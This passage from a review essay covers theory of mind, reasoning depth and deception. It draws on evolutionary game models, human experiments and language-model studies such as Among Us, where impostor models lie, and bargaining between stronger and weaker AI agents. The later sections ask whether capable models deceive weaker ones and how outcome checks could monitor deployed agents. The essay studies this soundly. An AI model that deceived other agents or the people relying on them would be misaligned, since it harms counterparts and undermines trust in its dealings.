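This helps explain why an agent can benefit from seeming random. The DoM(1) sender in the ultimatum game had to make expensive offers to seem random to a receiver. In this experiment, the researchers disguised the ToM1 and ToM2 algorithms as random processes, which helped the algorithms win. People who could have held their own against these algorithms lost because they didn't know they had an opponent. This is evidence that it matters whether people use their capacity for deeper reasoning, as well as how deeply they can reason.

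But the algorithms outguessed people without misleading them, and people beat ToM0 and ToM1 the same way. People could have broken even against any of these opponents by tossing a coin, so their tie with the ToM2 algorithm in the hide-and-seek version doesn't show that they modelled it correctly.

### Measuring depth before the game

Devaine and colleagues also gave their participants separate tests to check whether people who are better at reasoning about minds win more. One test measured how well people distinguish their own beliefs from someone else's, and another asked about stories in which characters have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Others measured empathy, memory, self-control and flexibility. None of the scores predicted how well people did against the algorithms in either version.

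Devaine and colleagues conclude that these abilities don't influence how well people outsmart such opponents. But with 26 participants and seven tests, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Understanding a story about nested beliefs may also be a different skill from forming such beliefs in 1.3 seconds.

Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, studied the same question using rock-paper-scissors. They recruited people online in the United States for three experiments. The opponents were programs that followed a stable pattern in one experiment, programs with partly random patterns in another, and other people in the third.

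The participants also filled in several questionnaires. The one that came closest to measuring depth, as this literature counts it, had stories about complicated social situations and questions that ranged from one person's belief to five nested beliefs. At the fifth order, a participant might have to say whether one character believes that another thinks that a third believes that a fourth knows what a fifth understands. Other questionnaires measured how well people read emotions from photographs of eyes, how they imagine a scene from another position, and how empathetic and rational they consider themselves.

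Of these measures, only recursive thinking was even moderately related to how well people played. The questionnaire measured it separately from the game, so this link isn't circular. Across all the measures, Nguyen and colleagues found that recursive thinking went together with reading emotions and spatial reasoning. People who scored high on this combination did better against the less predictable programs and against other people. People who scored high on a second combination, of interpersonal skills and rational ability, played worse.

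It is hard to say how much of the first result is due to depth. Following a story through five nested beliefs also requires memory, careful reading and patience, all of which would help someone spot patterns in an opponent's throws. Spatial reasoning belongs to the same combination, which suggests that something more general is involved, such as intelligence or paying attention during an online study.

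Even if depth was responsible, the result would be weak evidence about deception, because rock-paper-scissors gives players little reason to mislead each other. The studies that measured depth separately tested outguessing, while Wang and colleagues studied lies but estimated depth mainly from those lies.

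## Whether deception favours deeper reasoning in a population

Deeper reasoners can beat every shallower opponent they meet without ever taking over the population. For example, the first trader in a market who learns to bluff by walking away may do very well. If others copy her, she meets fewer people who fall for the bluff and more who use it themselves, and bluffing still takes her time and effort.

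Evolutionary game theory models populations in which successful types become more common. Under its usual rule, the replicator dynamic, a type's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. The rule can describe biological inheritance or people imitating those who do well.

### When an extra level stops paying

Suppose that shallow and deep traders meet at random, and that deep traders pay 1 point per meeting for their extra level of reasoning. When a deep trader meets a shallow one, she deceives him half the time, which gains her 4 points and costs him 1. In every other meeting both get what honest trade gives them, which counts as zero here. If v is the share of shallow traders, the averages are:

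Deep trader: 1/2 · 4 · v − 1 = 2v − 1

Shallow trader: −1/2 · 1 · (1 − v) = −(1 − v)/2

The extra level of reasoning gives no advantage once shallow traders fall to a third of the market. Below that share, shallow traders score higher than deep ones and become more common again, so the market settles at that share. Everyone then averages a third of a point less than if nobody had learned to bluff.

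A deep trader's earnings reach zero earlier, when half the traders are still shallow. But she wouldn't gain by giving up her extra level at that point, because other deep traders would then deceive her. The protection her depth provides becomes more valuable as deceivers become more common.

In a zero-sum game, the two effects cancel out. If the victim loses the 4 points the deceiver gains, the extra level is worth 2 points however many victims are left. Reasoning at that level subtracts only 1 point, so it spreads to everybody.

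When victims lose more than deceivers gain, an extra level of reasoning becomes more advantageous as shallow agents become rarer. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent who tricks a cooperator gets 5 points instead of 3, while the victim gets nothing instead of 3. If the trick works half the time and the extra level lowers an agent's score by 1.2 points, it is worth having only when fewer than 60% of agents are shallow. A few deep agents would therefore die out, but if they made up more than 40% of the population, deep reasoning would spread to the rest.

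### Why the naive can hold out

These calculations assume that agents always cooperate unless they are deceiving someone. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let this behaviour evolve together with depth.

Each agent in the model has a cognitive level of 1 or higher, and preferences that can differ from its actual payoffs. For instance, it might like cooperating for its own sake, or like punishing cheats. It acts on its preferences, but how fast its type spreads depends on its actual payoffs minus a penalty that increases with its level.

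In this model, agents meet at random, and the one with the higher level has some chance of deceiving the other. The deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do next, even that it will do something nobody in the population ever does. If the deception fails, or if both agents are at the same level, they see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

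Heller and Mohlin's main result covers games without ties between payoffs. In a stable population, everyone chooses the action that gives the two players the highest total, and everyone is at level 1. If players also have some way of punishing a cheat, such a population is stable exactly when the gain from cheating is no larger than what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception:

c = the smallest value of k(n) / q(n), for levels n of 2 and above

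Here k(n) is the number of points an agent loses by reasoning at level n, and q(n) is the chance that an agent at that level deceives one at level 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, assuming that no higher level gives a lower ratio, c is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4. Cheating a cooperator gains only 2 points, so cooperation is stable. If the extra level took away 0.8 points instead, c would be 1.6 and no population would be stable.

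Suppose that agents of the same type fail to cooperate when they meet. Newcomers who treated everyone else as that type does, but cooperated with one another, would earn more and spread. Now suppose that each type cooperates with its own kind but not with other types. Whichever type becomes slightly more common meets its own kind more often and earns more, so the mixture doesn't last. That leaves populations in which everyone cooperates with everyone. Deeper reasoning uses resources but earns nothing extra there, so agents that do without it do better, and the only remaining danger is a rare deceiver.

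Heller and Mohlin conjecture that when deception brings a net benefit, the population cycles endlessly between naive cooperators and mixtures of agents with different reasoning levels, who play less efficiently.

Cooperation is more fragile than the main result suggests. It depends on agents seeing each other's preferences whenever deception fails, so that they can punish cheats. Heller and Mohlin show that if agents sometimes fail to see these preferences, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma isn't stable, however much effort deception takes.

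The model also contains no nested beliefs. A level is only a rank that gives an agent power over those below it. Heller and Mohlin mention a referee's suggestion that a level could equally represent social caste, where higher-caste agents can sometimes dictate what lower-caste agents do. Their result therefore applies to any ability to exploit others that takes resources to maintain, including deeper reasoning.

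### Selection when depth is free

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, model the reasoning itself, without penalising agents for it. Their agents closely resemble the algorithms that people later played against at hide-and-seek, so the deeper ones must infer how their opponent learns.

Devaine and colleagues had every pairing of types from ToM0 to ToM4 play two games, and measured the payoffs after 512 rounds. One game was hide-and-seek. The other was the "battle of the sexes", in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, like a couple choosing between two restaurants.

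In hide-and-seek, the deeper agent always beat the shallower one, but its lead was smaller over a much shallower opponent than over one just below it in depth. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost of sophistication, which arises because deeper agents have more to estimate and so predict less accurately.

In the cooperative game, two ToM0 agents failed to coordinate, as did two ToM1 agents, but ToM1 agents earned the highest payoffs of all when their partner reasoned more deeply. Depth beyond ToM2 made no difference. Two ToM2 agents coordinated because one came to believe its partner was a ToM0 agent and the other came to believe its partner was a ToM1 agent, so they behaved like two agents of different depths.

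Devaine and colleagues then fed these payoffs into the replicator dynamic. When agents played only hide-and-seek, the types died out in order of depth, starting with ToM0, until only ToM4, the deepest type in the simulation, was left. When they played only the cooperative game, the population settled into a mixture of ToM1 and ToM2. Combining the games gave much the same mixture once cooperative encounters were common enough, and longer games required fewer of these encounters.

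Adding two other kinds of agent changed little. Agents that always played the equilibrium strategy never survived, and agents that repeated whatever had worked before survived only when games were very short.

Devaine and colleagues conclude that evolution can limit depth even when deeper reasoning carries no biological penalty. Their simulations support this, but the result depends mostly on cooperation. In pure competition, the informational disadvantage of depth shrinks the deeper agents' lead without reversing it, and a small lead is enough for a type to take over. The slight average advantage of third-order agents in the Groningen simulations might also be enough if depth carried no penalty. If each level added a fixed penalty, selection would stop favouring greater depth once a level's lead over the one below no longer made up for that penalty.

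Like those algorithms, these agents outguess their opponents without misleading them. When Devaine and colleagues describe ToM0 agents as "fooled" by ToM1 agents, they mean only that the ToM0 agents' predictions are almost always wrong.

### Being right without being smart

Shallow types can survive beside deeper ones even in competition. Stahl (1993), in *Evolution of Smartn Players*, studied a hierarchy of types in which smarter players best respond to less smart ones. He assumed that players knew exactly how common the types below them were, as Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evolution of a theory of mind*. Even so, smarter players did not end up with higher payoffs, because less smart players who chose the right action did equally well. For example, a trader who charges the best price out of habit earns as much as one who has worked it out.

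Mohlin (2009) came to a similar conclusion using the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models. Under assumptions he considers plausible, evolution leads to a mixture of types, all relatively unsophisticated.

Lenaerts and colleagues point out that Stahl's result seems to conflict with the success of deep agents in Devaine and colleagues' competitive game. The results probably differ because a habit can stay right in Stahl's setting but not in hide-and-seek, where an opponent who learns will soon exploit it.

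Habits also fail when agents keep meeting new games. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, Robalino and Robson (2016) show that agents that learn others' preferences then have a clear advantage, even if this takes slightly more cognitive effort. They can predict what others will do in a game nobody has played before, whereas agents that have only learned which actions work well must start again.

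This is a good reason for the first step of theory of mind to evolve, but it doesn't show that a second or third step would help. The advantage comes from better prediction, as it did in the Groningen group's unpredictable negotiations, and doesn't require deception.

Lenaerts and colleagues' own model does limit depth. They use the centipede game, in which two players alternate, and each either takes 80% of a pot of money, which ends the game, or passes. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass, so the players share 4 between them if the game ends at the fourth turn.

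Each agent starts with a belief about when others will take the money and then reasons for up to four steps. If Alice believes that others take at turn 3, she concludes after one step that she should take at turn 2, and after two steps that she should take at turn 1. Agents sometimes make mistakes in this reasoning.

In a population of 500 agents, two steps of reasoning became the most common depth and four the least common, even though deeper reasoning carried no penalty. The agents that spread were also optimists, meaning they overestimated how long others would wait. Optimism seems to balance deeper reasoning by making agents wait, since reasoning further makes them take the money sooner.

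The peak at two steps depends on how agents reason and whether the pot grows. Lenaerts and colleagues tried three reasoning rules and concentrated on the one that best matched human play. The other two favoured zero or one step. In a version of the game where the pot never grows, most agents didn't reason about others at all. So the resemblance to human depth comes partly from choosing the model to fit human data.

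The same four researchers also contributed a paper on optimistic beliefs in this kind of dilemma to a 2026 workshop on theory of mind and AI. In their introduction to the proceedings, *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) suggest that human biases can be an advantage in social reasoning by fostering trust and saving computing time. The optimists in the centipede game fit the point about trust, since they earn more by waiting longer to take the money.

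### An arms race that goes in circles

*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), by Stefan Sarkadi, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Heller and Mohlin. It simulates a society of agents with different levels of theory of mind, where deceivers compete with investigators who try to uncover deception. Investigators dominate deceivers only when the investigators reason one level deeper. This gives deceivers a reason to go deeper too, and Sarkadi concludes that deception drives higher levels of theory of mind to emerge.

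Heller and Mohlin don't rule out a race towards deeper reasoning, but they describe it as happening away from equilibrium or in special games such as rock-paper-scissors. Their main result doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors because some of its payoffs are tied. A calculation from their rules shows how a race can start in that game and why it doesn't go on forever.

Suppose the deeper player always deceives the shallower one and wins 1 point from it, while players at the same level tie on average. Level 1 carries no penalty, and each further level subtracts another 0.8 points from a player's score. The table shows what a newcomer at each level would earn.

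| Almost everyone is at | Level 1 earns | Level 2 earns | Level 3 earns | Level 4 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | **0.2** | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Level 2 | −1 | −0.8 | **−0.6** | −1.4 |
| Level 3 | **−1** | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.4 |

Level 2 does best among level-1 players, and level 3 does best among level-2 players, so reasoning depth rises at first. Once everyone is at level 3, they only tie with one another, and each has 1.6 deducted from its score for reasoning at that depth. A level-1 player in this population loses every match but still scores higher because it has no deduction. Moving up another level would increase the deduction by 0.8.

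The levels can also coexist. With 20% of players at level 1, 60% at level 2 and 20% at level 3, every type averages −0.8, and a level-4 player would earn less. Heller and Mohlin prove that a stable mixture exists when costs rise like this, although a population near it may keep circling it without settling. Everyone would be better off if nobody went beyond level 1, since they would all average zero.

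Sarkadi also describes the pattern in his simulation as a "dominance cycle". In a cycle, unlike a permanent climb towards deeper reasoning, naive agents return. Whether they do depends largely on the penalty for reasoning more deeply. If there is no penalty, as in Devaine and colleagues' simulations, no agent gains by becoming naive, and the deepest type wins. If the penalty keeps rising without limit as depth increases, depth must eventually stop increasing.

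The opposite conclusions also depend on what agents can gain without deceiving anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, naive agents can do well by cooperating, so deceivers must do better than that to spread. In hide-and-seek, agents can't gain by cooperating, and the same seems true of a deceiver and an investigator, since one succeeds when the other fails. A model is therefore likely to favour deeper reasoning if it consists entirely of such contests, and to limit depth if it includes enough cooperation.

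### Who meets whom

Heller and Mohlin assume that agents meet at random in an infinite population. They chose this to exclude other effects, since cooperation evolves more easily when similar agents tend to meet.

*Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) simulates a prisoner's dilemma in which agents mostly meet their neighbours. Defectors can hide their intentions at a cost, and conditional cooperators have some chance of seeing through them. Deceitful defectors sometimes do better when hiding is costly, and a better chance of detecting defectors doesn't always help cooperation, because the strategies beat one another in a cycle and form patterns in space. The study doesn't vary depth of reasoning, but it shows that the simple comparison of costs and gains may not hold outside randomly mixing populations.

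When deep agents meet each other, deceivers gain nothing from their depth, but agents that use theory of mind to find partners gain the most. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent that weights another agent's payoff in proportion to its confidence that the other is the same type as itself. This agent outcompeted simpler strategies under most conditions in evolutionary simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

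This agent needs recursion to tell a selfish partner from one that withholds help because it mistakes the agent for a selfish player. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the exponential growth in computation that ordinary nesting causes by having the agent keep one shared set of beliefs for everything a group of players has seen together. Alice then doesn't need separate models of what Bob thinks and what Bob thinks she thinks.

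The shortcut greatly reduces the computation needed for recursive reasoning, so how much computation deeper reasoning takes depends partly on how an agent represents other minds. But the shortcut assumes that players are right about what they have all seen, and a deceiver that could act out of sight might be able to exploit that.

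## What the results suggest about AI systems of unequal capability

Suppose the shopper and the rug seller each send an AI agent to haggle for them, and her agent is much more capable than his. The simulations of DoM(1) senders and DoM(0) receivers might seem to predict that her agent will mislead his. But they predict this only if four things are true:

- Her agent can predict what his will believe after each move, and what it will do as a result.
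- His agent doesn't expect the strategy that hers is using.
- Misleading his agent gets her a better deal than honest haggling would.
- His agent has no defence that works without a correct model of hers, such as a fixed price.

A difference in capability doesn't guarantee any of these. Her agent might even over-mentalise by looking for a strategy in a simple agent that has none.

Greater capability brings advantages besides recursive depth. If the buyer's agent is more capable, it may know more about rugs, plan further ahead, argue more persuasively, or contact fifty other sellers while the seller's agent is writing a reply. So a win by the stronger agent doesn't show that it reasoned more deeply or that it misled anyone.

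The argument that a shallower agent can't represent a deeper one doesn't carry over directly to large language models, which most recent experiments use. The DoM(0) receiver gives a disguised opponent a probability of zero, whereas a language model has trained on human writing that includes many stories about hagglers, card sharps and con artists, and can explain what a bluff is. It could still fail to suspect a bluff at the right moment, or encounter a trick that nobody has written about.

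### Games that separate the levels

To measure how many steps of reasoning a model takes, researchers need a game in which each depth leads to a different move. Arad and Rubinstein published such a game in 2012, called the 11–20 money request game. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes its rules. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and get what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, a level-2 player expects 19 and asks for 18, and so on.

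Economists have written about this game for years, so a language model may simply know the usual answers. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) changes the numbers to rule this out. In its version, players ask for between 50 and 70, and get a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly two less than the other player or 8 for asking for one less. Against an opponent who asks for 70, a model that copies the published strategy asks for 69 and earns 77, while one that works out the best response asks for 68 and earns 92.

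They also devised a game for five players in a circle. Each player asks for an amount between 1 and 20 and receives it, plus 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, or plus 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. If a level-0 player asks for 20, players at the next nine levels ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that had only learned to subtract 3 would give a wrong answer at level 4.

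In some games, a player's move doesn't reveal its level. Suppose two players divide ten items, and both get nothing if they claim more than ten between them. If a level 0 player claims six, then a level 1 player claims the other four, and a level 2 player claims six. A model that claims six could be reasoning at level 2 or not reasoning about the other player at all. Zhang and Sarkar found this problem in a negotiation game from an earlier test of language models.

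Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, on four games, against opponents from level 0 to level 9. When given a description of the opponent's depth, the models generally reasoned to the right depth, in tests that required up to ten steps. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from miscalculating a best response. When they had only 30 of the opponent's past moves to go by, their accuracy fell sharply, by amounts that varied between games.

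Memory of famous games can't easily explain the good results, so these models seem able to calculate a long chain of best responses. But they are worse at judging an opponent's depth from its play, which is the skill level-k players need most, since real opponents don't tell them their level.

The tests also don't show what a model does when it isn't asked to reason in levels. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) points out that earlier studies examined whether models play strategically but didn't isolate the mechanism behind their play. For example, if the winning guesses in the two-thirds game have been 33, 22 and 15, a model can arrive at 10 by reasoning about the other players or by continuing the series.

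*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that a language model chooses its level mainly by recognising the type of game and keeps that level throughout a repeated game, and that larger models choose higher levels. If this is right, a language model should be easier to outguess than a ToM2 agent, which keeps changing how it plays. An opponent would only have to identify the model's level once and then play one level above it.

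### Beliefs about beliefs in stories

Other tests use questions about characters in a story, and a question that looks fourth-order may not require fourth-order reasoning. For example, if Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched together as somebody moved the cake for the last time, the answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is the cake's actual location.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many separate events a reader needs to work out each layer of a belief in turn: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. A question is fully fourth-order only if it needs four events. Among the hardest questions in three existing tests, 36.2% passed in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM. In Hi-ToM, the answers to 85% of the fourth-order questions matched either the answer to a shorter question or the object's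 true location. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of theory-of-mind depth.

For each order, the researchers' own test, HOPTOM, has 200 questions that need a separate event for every layer. The table gives the percentage each model got right when the researchers asked for a direct answer.

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
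| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

Accuracy falls steeply between the first order and the fourth. You and colleagues suggest that the small rises at the fifth order may come from how they built the questions, because a model that names one of the earliest locations in the story has a good chance of being right.

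Three of the four models got more than a quarter of the first-order questions wrong, so they must have had trouble with following the stories as well as with nesting. People answered only about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, but that figure comes from a small pilot with three stories, which participants couldn't reread.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 got 36.5% of all the questions right, and Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's lighter line of models, got 36.2%.

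A model can also get much of the missing depth from a tool. You et al. had each model turn a story into a list of who saw what and who knew that they had seen it, and an ordinary program then looked up the answer. On the questions about narratives, GPT-6 Sol scored 58.0% when it wrote out its own reasoning and 78.4% with the program. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 43.2% to 77.0%, which almost closed the gap between them. However, the program needs a complete record of who saw what, and a deceiver has a strong incentive to keep that record incomplete.

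### A partner's mind or a partner's words

Stories test whether a model can follow beliefs that the story already describes, whereas an agent in a negotiation has to infer what its partner wants from what the partner says and offers. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 160 negotiations between agents from two model families over the terms of a job offer or a supply contract. Each agent had a private table showing how many points it would earn on each of five issues.

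The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but few of the deals were good. 76.6% of the deals missed the best outcome for both sides on one issue, even though both wanted the same thing. Deals picked at random from those both sides would accept did about as well on that issue.

To find out why, Li and colleagues kept the transcripts fixed and asked a language model 2,880 questions about what the negotiators wanted and believed. A negotiator's top priority was one of five issues, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 51.2% of the time when it answered from the other negotiator's position.

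The model then read the same transcripts as an uninvolved reader with a points table of its own. It identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's, and 51.6% when its table conflicted with it. The negotiator was unchanged, so the difference of 15 percentage points came from the reader's own stake. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed the identification rate by 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change it.

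Li and colleagues tested second-order beliefs by asking each negotiator what its partner believed the negotiator's top priority was. The answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, though that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. They conclude that the agents track the conversation better than they track their partner's mind, because the negotiator's answer and the partner's belief can both come from the shared transcript.

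This result favors a deceiver more than it seems to, because misleading a partner requires knowing what the partner believes, whether or not it is true. But a single model answered all 2,880 questions, so it was in effect predicting what it would say itself in the partner's position. Two agents built on the same model may agree for that reason alone. A strong model might find it harder to predict a weak one that interprets conversations differently, but this experiment doesn't test that.

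### Depth added by design

If depth itself gives an advantage, agents should do better when researchers build more of it into them. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser tried this in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), before most work on deception used language models. They trained agents by trial and error in a game where one red soldier tries to kill a general whom four blue soldiers are trying to rescue. There is also a green soldier, whose only goal is to harvest trees. The blue soldiers don't know who is on which team.

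Some red agents got a bonus for any action that would make others less likely to think they were red. To calculate the bonus, an agent had to estimate how its action would look to another soldier who might not have seen everything it had. This is second-order theory of mind. Aitchison and colleagues did not model higher orders because de Weerd and colleagues had found little benefit in them.

The bonus made the blue soldiers' beliefs less accurate. On average, they gave a player's true team a probability of 0.617 against these deceivers and 0.707 against ordinary red agents. A soldier who knew only the size of each team would have averaged 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceived soldiers did worse than if they had seen nothing, but the 95% confidence interval for the 0.617 average runs from about 0.54 to 0.70, which includes 0.659.

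The false beliefs helped the red team only a little. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a loss is −10 and a win is 10. In terms of Alon and colleagues' formula, the deceiver changed its victims' beliefs, but this did little to make them act in ways that helped the deceiver. Red agents without the bonus didn't learn to deceive at all.

*HARBOR*, the study of bidders in house auctions, reports a similar result for language models. All its theory-of-mind tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A bidder that knew its rivals' preferences gained much more from that knowledge when it could also choose from a menu of six tactics, such as raising a bid to drain a rival's budget. The menu raised its profit rate from 26.18% to 35.81%. Even a bidder that had to infer its rivals' preferences reached 32.54% with the menu.

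A bidder with second-order theory of mind could in principle mislead its rivals. If they noticed that it wanted farms, it could bid on other properties. It earned 22.68%, less than either rival in the same auctions and slightly less than a bidder with no theory of mind. But its rivals were also drawing inferences about it, and with only five auctions in each condition, small differences are weak evidence.

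Knowing what an opponent wants and using that knowledge are separate abilities. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) make this point about bargaining in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. When they told agents what the other side wanted, the agents considered it early in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals. They often gave up something the other side valued without asking for anything valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. Requiring agents to name what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual offers look more strategic but didn't make the agreements more efficient.

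### Hidden-role games between unequal models

None of those experiments set a strong model against a weak one. Hidden-role games come closer to that test, and a player with a secret role usually has to mislead the others to win.

*Hoodwinked* (2023) tested language models in a game where one player secretly kills the others, and the survivors discuss what happened and vote to banish a suspect. More advanced models were more effective killers than less advanced ones in 18 of 24 comparisons. The paper attributes this partly to what the killers said in the discussions, which is early evidence that deception tends to improve with capability.

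*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used a more complicated game with five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates do tasks around a map while impostors pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. After someone finds a body, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The researchers gave the models only the rules, with no examples of how to deceive.

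They ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, and gave each model separate ratings for deceiving and detecting. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

where R_i is its own rating and R_c is the average rating of the crewmates. An impostor rated 100 points above the crew should win 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above it should win 91%. After each game, an impostor's rating rises if it won and falls if it lost, by more when the result was unexpected.

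Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering, were much better impostors than other models, with DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the best. But small models and models without this training detected impostors about as well as the strongest models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI is improving deception more than detection.

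A similar pattern appeared in 400 games between Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, a model about a fifth of its size. Llama did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

If this asymmetry holds up, it's worrying, because weaker models won't catch up with deceivers just by becoming more capable. But the game's design may produce part of the asymmetry. The 2,054 games mixed models at random, with five crewmates against two impostors. A crewmate that is very good at spotting liars can still lose because the other four don't listen. Detection ratings would therefore vary less than deception ratings even if models differed just as much in both skills.

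The ratings also depend on who won, not on what players believed. Impostors can win by killing efficiently or surviving until the time limit, and crewmates can win by finishing their tasks. A model that plans well will get a high "deception" rating even if it never fools anyone in a discussion.

Talk may matter less than the ratings suggest. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed what language models said in 1,100 games of *Among Us*. Impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers rather than outright lies. They did this more under pressure from other players, but it rarely improved their chances of winning.

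Bluffing games offer less evidence about unequal models. The poker experiment in *Readable Minds* varied whether a model had memory and knowledge of the game, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model can bluff a weaker one.

### Bargaining between unequal models

Bargaining lets researchers measure an advantage in money. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models haggled over the prices of consumer goods. Among Qwen models of different sizes, larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers, whether they bargained with each other or with DeepSeek R1. The choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5 always buying, the price reduction varied by up to 14.9% between sellers.

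The most realistic trial so far, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), involved real people's belongings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees a $100 budget each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then bargained for them without further human involvement. The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of instead getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

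In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice over the four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences were 12% or 13% of a typical price. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

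The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. For the same item, changing the buyer changed the price by only $2.45, so the $5.55 gap probably also reflects differences in which items these pairs traded.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, they rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 and deals by Opus at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance alone would often produce a split that uneven.

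But nobody checked whether the Opus agents had misled the Haiku agents. Opus may have got better prices by opening with higher ones, attracting more bidders or conceding more slowly. Its higher price for a lab-grown ruby, for example, looks more like the result of better selling than of deception. Opus asked for $60 and let several buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35.

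Stronger models don't always get the larger share either. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal as a buyer in one test, compared with $2,059 for the more advanced GPT-5.2. These averages exclude deals in which either side lost money, which could overstate the performance of a model that makes more such deals. The study concludes that greater capability leads to more balanced deals. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, often captured all the available gains when selling a house. GPT-4o-mini tended to settle at $225,000 however strong a position the researchers gave it.

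A narrow program can also beat a general one. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, GPT-4o agents, and Bayesian statistical agents built for the task. The statistical agents earned the most. The GPT-4o agents earned about as much as people but conceded readily, which could invite exploitation, according to the study. So knowing which of two systems is better at general tasks does not reliably predict which will exploit the other in a particular game.

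### Will stronger systems reliably deceive weaker ones?

The hidden-role games give the best support for this prediction. Stronger models won more often in roles that reward deception, and at least in *Among Us*, weaker models didn't make up for this with better detection. The bargaining trials also suggest that the losing side may not realise it has lost, which would let a deceiver repeat a trick.

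But "reliably" is a much stronger claim than "more often on average". The language models in Li and colleagues' negotiations had nothing like the DoM(1) sender's perfect model of its victim. Telling them that they could misrepresent their priorities also made little difference to how much value the deals wasted, which was 21.6% of what was available, compared with 19.5% when they had to be honest. (This measures the loss to both sides together, so it could hide a gain by one at the other's expense.)

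It's also unclear how quickly deception would get easier as the capability gap widened. The Qwen results are about prices, and the other contests mostly compare a few models that differ in many ways at once. Researchers could pair one strong model with a series of weaker ones, give both sides the same market information and number of turns, and ask each weaker model what it believed after every message. Comparing a strong model that could lie with one that had to be honest would show how much of its advantage came from deception. If the weaker models' false beliefs and losses grew steadily with the gap, the prediction would be better supported.

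### Can weaker systems cope by checking outcomes?

A weaker system can notice that it keeps getting bad deals without understanding the trick behind them. In the ultimatum game, Alon and colleagues' anomaly detector made deception much more expensive for a sender that the receiver couldn't model. The best evidence from language models comes from Li and colleagues. The negotiations they studied read like successful ones, and only a comparison with all the possible deals showed how much value the agents had wasted. They recommend using the same comparison to monitor deployed agents, instead of counting how often the agents reach agreement.

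A weak agent's confidence is a poor guide to how well it is doing. Li and colleagues' model had an average confidence of 0.537 when it correctly identified a negotiator's top priority and 0.520 when it was wrong. An alarm triggered by low confidence would therefore rarely go off at the right time.

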